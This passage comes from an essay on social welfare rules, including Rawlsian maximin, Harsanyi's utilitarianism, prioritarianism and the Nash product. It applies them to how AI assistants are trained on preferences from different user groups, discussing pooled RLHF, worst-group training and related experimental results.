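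Another reason is *publicity*, the requirement that a principle of justice work when everyone knows about it. Estimates of total utility are so speculative that people who lose by them will suspect the calculation. Rawls compares a doughnut chain that negotiates with each franchisee, trying to take more from the prosperous shops, with one that charges them all the same fixed percentage. He thinks the fixed terms do better because franchisees can trust them. He also argues that a public commitment to benefit everyone supports the self-respect of those who have least, while a public commitment to total utility may damage it.

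In his first book, Rawls also connected the difference principle with Immanuel Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. He thought that lowering the prospects of the less favoured even further to raise those of others treats the less favoured as means. Harsanyi replied that using someone as a means normally involves using their body or abilities, and that even taking their property without permission would stretch the phrase. Giving a resource to a person who benefits more from it does none of these things to the person who goes without, as long as that person had no prior right to it. If it did count as using them, he added, sacrificing someone's important need to another's trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong. His reply seems right about the wording of Kant's principle, though the arguments from reciprocity and publicity don't depend on that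 principle.

### From two people to everyone

The economist Peter Hammond found a way to leximin that needs no imagined agreement. His axiom concerns a choice that affects only two people, where one of them is worse off whichever option society chooses. Suppose policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ give everyone except users $i$ and $j$ the same utility, and

$$u_i(\pi') < u_i(\pi) < u_j(\pi) < u_j(\pi')$$

*Hammond equity* then requires that $\pi$ be at least as good as $\pi'$. From $\pi'$ to $\pi$, the worse-off user gains and the better-off user loses but remains better off. The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter. The older Pigou–Dalton principle, which *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) discusses alongside it, applies to such a change only if the gain equals the loss.

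d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, combine a strict version of this axiom, under which $\pi$ is actually better, with three others. The Pareto principle is one. *Anonymity*, like the Principle of Impartiality, ignores which person has which utility. *Independence* means that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two. They prove that leximin is the only rule satisfying all four, and they credit the method of proof to Hammond.

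Three users are enough to show how the argument works. One policy gives them 2, 10 and 10, and another gives them 4, 7 and 7. We can get from the first to the second in small steps:

1. Raise the first user from 2 to 3 and lower the second from 10 to 6. By Hammond equity, (3, 6, 10) is at least as good as (2, 10, 10).
2. Raise the first user from 3 to 3.5 and lower the third from 10 to 6. By the same axiom, (3.5, 6, 6) is at least as good as (3, 6, 10).
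3. Everyone prefers (4, 7, 7) to (3.5, 6, 6), so it is better by the Pareto principle.

It follows that (4, 7, 7) is better than (2, 10, 10), although its total is 18 instead of 22. The same proof works if a million users start at 10 instead of two, but the first user's gain at each step would be smaller. Anyone who accepts the axiom for every pair of people must therefore let one person's gain outweigh any number of larger losses. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves a general result of this kind, extending a standard of equity for two-person conflicts to all social choices.

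So we have to decide whether the axiom is acceptable for two people. It seems reasonable when someone comfortable loses a little and someone struggling gains substantially, but it also applies when the comfortable person loses 4 points and the struggling person gains a hundredth of a point. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves attribute the axiom to "extremist equity considerations". Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, point out that it can even conflict with concern about inequality. It ranks the utilities (11, 11, 1,000, 1,000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1,000, 1,000). Moving from the second to the first takes 89 points from one person and gives 1 to another, and the Gini index and several other standard measures count the result as more unequal.

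Weaker premises lead to similar conclusions. Tungodden (1999), in *Hammond Equity*, derives leximin from a much weaker condition on two-person conflicts. Bosmans and Ooghe apply a version of the axiom only when one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off. They combine it with anonymity, a weak Pareto principle, and a requirement that small changes in utilities produce only small changes in the ranking. Leximin violates the last requirement, and maximin is the only rule that meets them all. Maximin also suits training better because it gives the developer a single score to raise, whereas no single score can reproduce every leximin ranking.

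### The dispute over probabilities

Harsanyi thought maximin was a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty and therefore a bad foundation for justice. He wrote that someone who really lived by it could never cross a street. In his main example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires flying out the next day, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of taking it is death, so a person following maximin would stay in New York however safe the flight was. Expected utility theory also takes into account how likely a crash is. If death has utility 0, the excellent job 1 and the dull job 0.99, Chicago is the better choice as long as the chance of a fatal crash is below 1 percent.

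Rawls agreed that using maximin for all decisions under risk would be irrational, and replied that he had never proposed it. Harsanyi's traveller to Chicago has good evidence about the risk of a plane crash, while the parties in the original position have no evidence about their place in society. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what a rational person does without such evidence.

Harsanyi argued that a person in the original position can't avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose one of two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you act as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, Harsanyi claimed, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility has a probability of one, or nearly one. In the original position, this means acting as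 if you were almost sure to be the worst-off person in society, and he saw no rational justification for that.

The claim needs a qualification, because no single belief explains how maximin treats the two bets. The first bet turns out worst if the candidate loses and the second if the candidate wins, and these outcomes can't both be nearly certain. But this doesn't make maximin look any better. It ranks each bet equal to having no bet, since the worst result in every case is getting nothing, and most people would think it foolish to refuse a free chance of $100.

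Rawls had several reasons for excluding probabilities. He held that people should base a serious decision on a probability only if evidence supports it. The parties would assign equal chances to each place only because they had no evidence favouring one over another. They are also choosing for their descendants, to whom the decision must seem responsible. Harsanyi thought this last point counted against Rawls, because everyone except the worst-off person would have a legitimate complaint against an ancestor who had given one position such extreme priority.

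Rawls also doubted that the expected utility in Harsanyi's argument meant anything. A person normally works out expected utility from their own preferences, but Harsanyi's chooser averages numbers based on many people's preferences, as if the chooser had no aims and would accept anyone's. Rawls's parties know that they have deep commitments, though they don't know which, and they want to protect them. This objection applies even if we accept that the chooser is equally likely to be anyone.

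Excluding probabilities doesn't by itself lead to maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) describes other rules for choosing in complete ignorance. One, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what you get and the best you could have had in the same circumstances. Someone who doesn't know which of the three groups of users they belong to could regret P by at most 2 points, because a member of C would have had 4 under Q. They could regret Q by 3, because a member of A would have had 10 under P. Under Savage's rule, they should therefore choose P, whatever the sizes of the groups.

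Peres prefers maximin on practical grounds. It is simple enough for people with little information to agree on, and it fits the common expectation that we should be more careful when deciding for others than for ourselves. The second reason is relevant to training because a developer is deciding for other people, but it supports caution about serious harm more clearly than absolute priority for whoever has the lowest score.

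Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi represent different moral ideals, and that it is a mistake to treat their dispute as a technical one about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, in which each person's utility counts as part of one social total. Rawls excludes probabilities, which expresses an ideal of autonomy and reciprocity between separate persons. Decision theory gives no way to choose between these ideals. This reading also fits Harsanyi's second defence of equal probabilities, as a moral principle of giving everyone equal weight.

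### Applying the arguments to an assistant

A developer can survey its users and estimate how many belong to each group, so it isn't in Rawls's position of ignorance. If the veil hides only who each person is, a self-interested chooser still knows that 70 of the 100 users are in group A and picks P, as in Harsanyi's case. To argue for Q from uncertainty, the developer has to ignore the group sizes deliberately, and it needs a moral reason to do that.

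Rawls offers a reason to ignore the numbers in matters like religious freedom, where he thinks that how many people share a conviction shouldn't decide how much protection it gets. That reason could apply if an assistant used in a school refused to discuss a minority's religion respectfully, but it is hard to see why it should apply to the length of an answer about necklaces. Ignoring the numbers everywhere would assume that ten people's claims are as strong as seventy people's, which utilitarians dispute.

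The other two conditions for using maximin also depend on what is at stake. The table doesn't show whether Group C's 4 under Q is a satisfactory minimum, or whether its 2 under P means mild annoyance or dangerous medical advice. If every policy is good enough for everyone, the risk of ending up in C is no reason to give up a large gain elsewhere. But if P gives some people advice that injures them, it is reasonable to avoid P even when the chooser knows the odds.

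The reasons that don't involve risk are also somewhat weaker for AI assistants. Rawls distinguishes a political society from associations such as churches, which people can leave. He writes that telling someone who objects to their country's laws that they can emigrate doesn't justify those laws, though a similar answer may be acceptable for an association. Most users can cancel a subscription or switch to another assistant, so they are less likely to be stuck with a permanent disadvantage. The strains of commitment are a better argument when an employer or benefits office requires someone to use a particular assistant, or when the competing assistants all neglect the same group.

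Reciprocity is also difficult to apply, because Rawls's argument concerns fair terms of cooperation among citizens who produce the goods they divide, while many users contribute only fees and sometimes feedback to the making of an assistant. Publicity is easier to apply. A developer can announce that it won't improve the average by making any listed group worse off than it is now, and outsiders can test whether it kept the promise. This promise is weaker than maximin, and a developer who maximises the total above a fixed minimum could make a similar one.

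Rawls's reply to the economist Francis Edgeworth applies most directly to AI assistants. Edgeworth had suggested that self-interested people would accept utilitarian policies because their gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Rawls answered that this works only if the decisions are small and people change places more or less at random. A larger decision, such as removing a tariff on food, may permanently change the relative position of landowners and industrial workers. An assistant answers many small requests, so Edgeworth's assumption could hold for users who are in the majority on one prompt and in the minority on the next, but it fails for people who are in the minority on almost every prompt because of their language, disability or religion. Developers could check whether the same annotators lose across many different prompts.

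### What people choose behind a veil

Researchers have also put people in situations resembling the original position. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe the best-known experiments in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of students, usually five, learned about and discussed several principles for distributing income. They could choose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, maximise the average, or maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed floor or a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Each group tried to agree unanimously on one principle. Participants were then assigned an income class at random and paid accordingly, so their choice affected how much money they could receive.

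About four in five groups chose to maximize average income subject to a floor, and almost none chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. Preferences were broadly the same in the United States, Canada and Poland. The winning principle closely resembles restricted utility, the rival Rawls considered most serious. But the students were dividing an afternoon's earnings, not making a permanent agreement about their whole lives, and a low draw cost them very little. Their choices are weak evidence about what Rawls's parties would do, but they show that people can reason impartially and still reject maximin.

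Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, used a similar method for an AI assistant. Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an assistant that would help members of a group. Participants' choices affected what they earned, and the researchers preregistered two of the studies, recording their plans in advance. In the version that Google DeepMind (2023) describes, players harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The assistant could either help mainly where it would increase the group's total harvest most or give priority to the disadvantaged players.

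In a game studied by Weidinger and colleagues, some participants chose who should get help without knowing their own position, behind a "veil of ignorance", while others knew theirs. Those behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off, and more often explained their decision in terms of fairness. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference, which supports Rawls's claim that concern for the worst-off needn't come from fear of ending up among them. Participants who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. These patterns appeared both when people read a description of the game and when they played it.

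The task was simpler than training a language model. Everyone wanted more wood, so the players disagreed about who should get help, not about what good help was. They also had only two principles to choose from, and neither included a floor like the one Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Someone who wanted a decent minimum for everyone and a high total above it might well have chosen to help the disadvantaged players. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they would like the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in a wide range of cultures.

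The two sets of experiments are compatible if people want to protect those at the bottom without giving them absolute priority. For a developer, the result would then depend on how high the guaranteed minimum is set. In the example of the hundred users, maximising the total while guaranteeing each user at least 2 selects P, and any higher minimum up to 4 selects Q.

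## Positions between the total and the minimum

Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a floor, which is the simplest compromise between the total and the minimum. The floor prevents the intolerable outcomes that maximin is meant to avoid, and above it a gain counts the same whoever receives it.

The main weakness is that somebody has to pick the floor, and people on either side of it get very different treatment. With a floor of 3, no gain to group A can outweigh a small gain to a user at 2.9, while a user at 3.1 has no more claim to help than a user at 10. Raising the floor reduces total utility less than the four policies suggest, because a policy draws its answers at random, so the developer can usually mix two policies. To raise the floor from 2 to 2.1, the developer can use Q 5 percent of the time and P otherwise. This raises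 each user in C to an expected 2.1 and lowers total utility by 9.5 points, compared with 190 for switching entirely from P to Q.

A floor can also be impossible to meet. None of the four policies gives everyone 5, so a developer who wants that must decide how to measure which policy comes closest. P, Q and R each leave ten users below 5, so a developer who counts only the number of users below the floor would choose P, which has the highest average of the three. If the size of the shortfall matters, the developer would choose Q, because its users fall short by 10 points in total, compared with 30 for P.

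### Extra weight for the worse-off

Prioritarianism has no such line. Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, define it as ranking outcomes by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(u_i)$$

where $f$ is strictly increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it always rises with utility but rises more slowly at higher levels. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, imagine giving the same increase in well-being to Andre or to Beatrice, who is better off. If $f$ is the square root, raising Andre from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the sum, and raising Beatrice from 9 to 10 adds 0.16. Andre's gain counts for more, but a large enough gain for Beatrice would outweigh it.

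The best argument for this rule is that it gives priority to the worse-off while keeping many of the utilitarian rule's orderly properties. It satisfies the Pareto principle, so it never favours levelling down, and small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking. It is also *separable*, which means that the utilities of people unaffected by a choice don't influence how the options are ranked. Maximin isn't separable, because if the users in B got 1 under both P and Q, it would rank the two policies equally, even though the choice would matter just as much to C as before.

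Prioritarianism's main weakness is that it's unclear what $f$ applies to. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that prioritarians have struggled to give their claim precise content. Some apply $f$ to a basic quantity of well-being and others to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and she regards these as entirely distinct theories. Without an independent measure of well-being, we can't tell whether a set of utilities already includes the curve that $f$ is supposed to add.

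When there is risk, a prioritarian, like a follower of maximin, has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose one policy gives every user a utility of 4 for certain and another gives every user an even chance of 0 or 9. Every user prefers the second policy, which has an expected utility of 4.5. But a prioritarian who averages the square roots of the final outcomes prefers the first, which scores 2 against 1.5 for the second.

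### Arrow's limit

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a single family of rules connects average utility to maximin. Arrow started with any positive numbers $U$ that represent a person's preferences between outcomes that involve no risk. Only the order of these numbers matters, so any increasing function of $U$ represents the same preferences, including $-U^{-a}$ for any $a>0$. Any function of this form could be the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and a larger $a$ means more aversion to risk.

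Someone with an equal chance of being each of $n$ people then ranks policies by

$$V = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^{-a}$$

Converting this back to the original scale doesn't change the ranking. With the average in place of Arrow's sum, the result is

$$W_a = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^{-a}\right)^{-1/a}$$

$W_a$ is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the policy. It can't be below the lowest utility, $m$, because nobody has less than that. It can't be above $n^{1/a}m$, because the worst-off person alone contributes $m^{-a}/n$ to the average inside the brackets. As $a$ grows, $n^{1/a}$ approaches 1, so $W_a$ approaches $m$. Maximin is therefore the limit of average utilitarianism as risk aversion grows.

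In the example of the hundred users, with every user counted equally, P scores −15.3 on Arrow's sum at $a=1$ and Q scores −15.8, so P still ranks higher. At $a=2$, the sharply curved utility that favoured Q under Sen and Weymark's objection, P scores −3.76 and Q scores −2.61, so Q ranks higher. The ranking changes near $a=1.16$. The table gives $W_a$ for a wider range of $a$, since the same formula yields the plain average at $a=-1$ and the geometric mean as $a$ approaches 0.

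| $a$ | Corresponding rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Average utility | 8.40 | 6.50 |
| 0 | Nash product | 7.69 | 6.42 |
| 1 | | 6.52 | 6.32 |
| 2 | | 5.16 | 6.19 |
| 10 | | 2.52 | 5.01 |
| ∞ | Maximin | 2 | 4 |

If the developer can mix the two policies, the change from P to Q is gradual. Applied to expected utilities, the rule starts to mix in Q at about $a=0.46$, uses Q 76 percent of the time at $a=2$, and uses only Q from about $a=3.2$.

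Arrow concluded that maximin isn't really opposed to average utilitarianism. But a high $a$ still differs greatly from an infinite one, because the number of users in each group matters at every finite value. At $a=2$, P would rank first again if A had more than 18 users for each user in C. Arrow's result doesn't affect Rawls's argument from reciprocity, which isn't about risk.

Arrow's step also gives a reason to be a prioritarian. In *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), Adler and Holtug start from premises much like Harsanyi's and drop only the assumption that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. If people should instead be cautious about those risks, the premises lead to a prioritarian ranking, and the curve describing that caution serves as $f$.

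### The Nash product

The rule at $a=0$ arose separately in bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the agreement with the greatest product of their gains, where a gain is what someone gets beyond what they would have without an agreement. Applied to a population, the rule maximises $\prod_i u_i$, which is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the $u_i$.

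The Nash product is most appealing when 51 users want one answer and 49 want another. Maximising the sum always gives the majority's answer, and maximin gives each answer half the time. The Nash product gives the first answer with the probability $p$ that maximises $51\ln p + 49\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.51, so each side gets its answer in proportion to its size. The groups' utilities also don't need to use the same units, because doubling all of C's utilities multiplies every policy's score by the same factor.

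The product is higher for P when each user has equal weight, as the table shows, but higher for Q when each group has equal weight. In the second case, P scores 10 × 6 × 2 = 120 and Q scores 7 × 6 × 4 = 168. The sum is higher for P in both cases, by 18 to 17 when groups have equal weight.

The main weakness is that the result depends on the baseline used to measure gains. Suppose A's users could get 6 from a rival assistant, while B and C would have nothing. The product of the three groups' gains is then 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 under P and 1 × 6 × 4 = 24 under Q, so P wins. The rival assistant has strengthened A's position relative to that of C, which has no alternative. Bargaining realistically works this way, but a developer worried about people with no alternative would want the opposite. The product can also give a small group a veto. If C's users could get 2 elsewhere, they would gain nothing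 from P, and P's score would be zero however much the other ninety gained.

### Uses in training

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to train one policy on comparisons from several parties, and prove how close it can get to the best policy under the Nash, utilitarian and maximin rules. In their example, half the population prefers answer A to B and B to C, with utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half has the reverse order. The pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so a single reward model trained on them can't show that B is a compromise, and training may settle on A or C by chance. If the developer records who made each comparison and learns the two rewards separately, the Nash product and maximin both favour B over always giving A or always giving C. The utilities sum to 1 for every answer, so the utilitarian rule ranks all three equally.

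*TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the average and adds a Nash term to it. The training objective sums each group's reward plus a multiple of that reward's logarithm. The models in the study adapt to a user's profile, which can make answers to factual questions less accurate for some social groups than for others. On StereoSet, a test of social bias, adding the logarithm raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 61 to 77 percent and average accuracy from 71 to 79 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 71 to 80 percent. The groups were simulated, and a correct answer for one takes nothing away from the others. The experiment therefore shows that the term can help a neglected group, but it does not show what the term does when preferences conflict.

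*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims for proportionality directly, with a rule that the probability of an answer must reflect the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons cannot guarantee exact proportions, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons. The researchers instead work out which shares are consistent with the data and choose a policy that suits them. Their measure of proportionality ignores everything below each person's first choice, which can rule out a good compromise. If B were worth 0.6 to both halves of the population in the example from Zhong and colleagues, exact proportionality would still give A and C half the time each, for an expected utility of 0.5 for each half.

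The Nash product and the rules at other finite values of $a$ above −1 need a scale with a true zero, which preference training doesn't supply. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out this requirement in a table of which rules each kind of utility information allows. Adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry score fits people's choices equally well, but adding 10 to every utility in the example changes the winner at $a=2$ from Q to P. It also makes P win the Nash product with equal groups, by 3,840 to 3,808. The sum and maximin choose the same policies as before.

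A developer could set each group's zero at its average score for the reference model's answers, but this again makes the result depend on a starting point. The developer could instead maximise the sum of $-e^{-ku_i}$, which also approaches maximin as $k$ grows. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change how this sum ranks the options, though changing the unit can.

### What people choose as a compromise

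Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the sum or the Nash product. They asked American participants to advise a health department on which of three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, was the best compromise. In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher sum, but the second has the higher product. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life.

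Participants saw either the numbers alone or charts as well. In one chart the proposal with the largest area had the highest sum, and in the other the proposal with the largest volume had the highest product. The researchers collected 216 answers in each condition to scenarios where the two rules disagreed:

| Charts shown | Chose the Nash option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
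| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

The preference was strong even when the chart illustrated the sum. Participants also favoured the Nash option in scenarios where it differed from the maximin option. The answers without charts are less reliable, because only 42 percent of those participants chose the best option when both rules agreed on it, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

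The results are better evidence against the plain sum than for the Nash product, because Moore and colleagues also considered a sum with a penalty for inequality, and at moderate settings it matched the Nash product in every scenario they tested. The wording of the question may also have influenced people, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. The groups were always the same size, so the study doesn't show whether people would choose P or Q when C has ten users and A has seventy.

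### Who should set the exponent

If $a$ represents aversion to risk, a developer could estimate it from the gambles users accept for themselves. This fits Harsanyi's approach and gives users some say in the value of $a$. But some users are more cautious than others, and Arrow conceded to Rawls that people with different utility functions would each maximise a different sum.

Another method is to infer the exponent from decisions that someone has already made. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this from a policymaker's judgements about which of two lists of utilities is better, even when those judgements are noisy. For instance, a developer who chose Q over P would reveal an $a$ above about 1.16. This method could expose a company that announces one priority and trains for another, but it can't show that a priority is right.

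The developer can also postpone the decision. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a small set of policies in which at least one scores close to the best possible for any value of $a$ from −1 upwards. They tested the method on problems such as allocating health workers' calls to mothers in India, not on language models. In the health-worker problem, a single policy achieved at least 92 percent of the best score under every rule in the family, and a set of two raised this to 98 percent. In the example of the hundred users, Q always achieves at least 77 percent of the best score, while P falls to 50 percent under maximin. An undecided developer therefore has a reason to prefer Q, provided the utilities have a meaningful zero.

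Somebody still has to choose from the set, and the developer should be able to explain this moral decision to users. One way is to say how much more a small gain counts for someone who has half as much as someone else. It counts $2^{a+1}$ times as much, which is a factor of one for the average, two for the Nash product and eight at $a=2$. People might reasonably accept a factor of two for the length of answers and want a much higher one for medical advice that could injure someone, so a single factor for everything an assistant does would be hard to defend.

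## What the two kinds of training optimise, and what experiments found

Researchers who propose worst-group objectives usually test them against pooled training. Pooled training doesn't maximise average utility, though researchers often describe it as training for the average user. Most of the results therefore shouldn't be read as comparisons between maximin and the utilitarian rule.

### What pooled training maximises

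Chakraborty and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to pooled data reproduces, as closely as it can, the average of the groups' choice probabilities. For one pair of answers, let $\eta_g$ be group $g$'s share of the comparisons and $d_g$ the number of points by which its members prefer the first answer. The score gap $\Delta$ that fits the data satisfies

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \sum_g \eta_g\,\sigma(d_g)$$

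where $\sigma(t)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing an answer that leads by $t$ points. The utilitarian rule would use the average gap, $\sum_g \eta_g d_g$. The two can disagree because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, however much somebody cares.

*The Sign Estimator* gives an example with two types of user. Seventy percent prefer the first answer by 1 point, and the other 30 percent prefer the second by $M$ points. The formula gives these results:

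| $M$ | Average utility of first answer minus second | Share of choices for first answer | Pooled score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59.2% | +0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

The second answer has the higher average utility once $M$ passes about 2.3, but the pooled reward model scores the first answer higher at every $M$. Nobody could correct this from the anonymous comparisons alone, because a population in which everyone preferred the first answer by 0.047 points would also choose it 51.2 percent of the time, and for that population the first answer would be better. *The Sign Estimator* credits Gölz and colleagues with a general proof that such data can't always reveal average utility.

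The same thing can happen in the example of the hundred users. Suppose Q were worth 40 to each user in C instead of 4. The total would then favour Q by 1,010 to 840. But if users compared the two directly, about 77 percent of their choices would still go to P, and the pooled reward model would still score P higher. A group can therefore do badly under pooled training even when the utilitarian rule would favour the option that group prefers, so evidence that pooled training neglects minorities isn't necessarily evidence against maximising the total.

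With many features and many users, the result is a weighted average of people's preferences. *The Sign Estimator* shows that when differences between answers follow a normal distribution, each user's weight is the average variance of their choices. On a single pair, someone who picks the same answer 60 percent of the time has a variance of 0.24, and someone who picks it 99 percent of the time has a variance of about 0.01. The formula implies that the influence of the most decided users levels off, as it does for the 30 percent in the table, because their weight shrinks only about as fast as their preferences grow. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that training ignores these users in the limit.

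*The Sign Estimator* cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooled training follows the *Borda count*, a voting rule under which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 55 labellers rank three answers X, Y, Z, another 45 rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. X earns 110 points, Y 145 and Z 45, so Y comes first. If the developer had never shown anyone Z, X would have beaten Y by 55 to 45. The order of X and Y in the reward model depends on which other answers the developer included, whereas the sum of utilities would rank X and Y the same way in both cases.

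Researchers measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average a method achieves. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the best known methods keep this ratio below a constant. In the example with two types of user, the loss from pooled training grows without limit as $M$ increases.

### Getting closer to the sum

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a small change to how developers fit the reward model. The usual loss depends on how confidently the model predicts each choice, while the new one depends only on whether the model ranks the two answers as the labeller did. This recovers the order of average utilities if users' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. When two answers have equal average utility, every user who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, so each answer wins half the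 comparisons. If one answer has a higher average utility, it wins more than half.

The researchers tested the method on "digital twins", simulated users calibrated to real people. The angle between the learned preferences and the true average fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreements with the population's true preferences fell from 12 to 8 percent. The simulation didn't assume symmetry, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But it still fails in the table's example, where the first answer wins 51.2 percent of comparisons at $M=10$. A small group with intense preferences makes the distribution lopsided, and worst-group training is supposed to protect groups like this.

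A developer who knows who made each comparison can do better. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with a list of weights $\theta_n$ for person $n$. They summarise a policy by an *impact* vector $\psi$, which records how much of each feature its choices deliver, compared with choosing at random. Person $n$'s welfare is then

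$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

To maximise the sum, the developer averages everyone's $\theta_n$ and moves $\psi$ as far as possible in that direction. The attainable vectors form a convex set, so this is a well-understood linear optimisation problem. The developer can also maximise the sum while limiting how much any person or group may lose, and maximin is a special case of such a limit. Once the developer knows people's preferences, choosing between the sum and the minimum therefore means choosing a goal within the same problem.

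Wojtowicz and colleagues say that standard RLHF "largely sidesteps" this choice. They also show that when labellers choose consistently and each supplies the same share of labels for every question, the fitted choice model gives people the same expected welfare as picking one labeller at random and following that person's wishes. If labellers split 70 to 30 between two answers, this means giving those answers 70 and 30 percent of the time, which is fairly even-handed. Maximising the reward afterwards pushes the split towards the majority, as in the earlier 60:40 example.

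### Worst-group training, step by step

The method that Chakraborty and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF needs comparisons with a record of who made each one. It has two stages. In the first, the developer finds the groups and fits their reward models:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that best predicts all their choices.
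3. Refit each reward model on the annotators now assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.

In the second stage, the developer trains the policy:

1. Have the policy answer a batch of prompts, and let each group's reward model score the answers.
2. Find the group with the lowest average score.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drift, and repeat.

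Written as one objective, this is

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward model. Take two groups that want opposite answers, and a reference model that gives the first group's answer 90 percent of the time. The second group has the lower score, so each update makes its answer more common until both groups stand at one half. From then on the lowest place passes back and forth, and the policy stays close to an even mixture as long as the penalty is small. Finding the lowest group presupposes that the reward models score on the same scale.

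Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. It sets a lower limit on a group's regret under pooled training, and the limit rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. This explains why small, unusual groups fare badly, but it isn't a reason to prefer maximising the minimum over maximising the sum, because any single policy leaves someone with regret when groups want incompatible things. In the example with two groups, the even mixture leaves each group with a regret of one half, because each group's own best policy would give it 1.

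### The results from 2024

The first experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model even then, to continue film reviews. The simulated majority, which made up 80 percent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while worst-group training produced short, positive ones. The two groups weren't really in conflict, because the majority barely cared about length and the minority barely cared about tone, so a short, positive review suited both. Any method that took account of both preferences should have produced one.

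A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, following written descriptions of what each group liked. The researchers first fitted a single reward model to two groups in different proportions and checked how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Reported total |
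|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so at 10:1 the reward model did worse than guessing for the minority. The fall in the total is less informative, because the reported figure counts the two groups equally whatever their size. If we weight them 10 to 1, as in the training data, the total at that ratio becomes 0.689, slightly above the 0.686 for equal groups.

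The researchers then trained policies for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu model, judging by each group's preferences. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained policies won:

| Group | Worst-group training | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, majority | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| First pair, minority | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
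| Second pair, majority | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Second pair, minority | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Third pair, majority | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Third pair, minority | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

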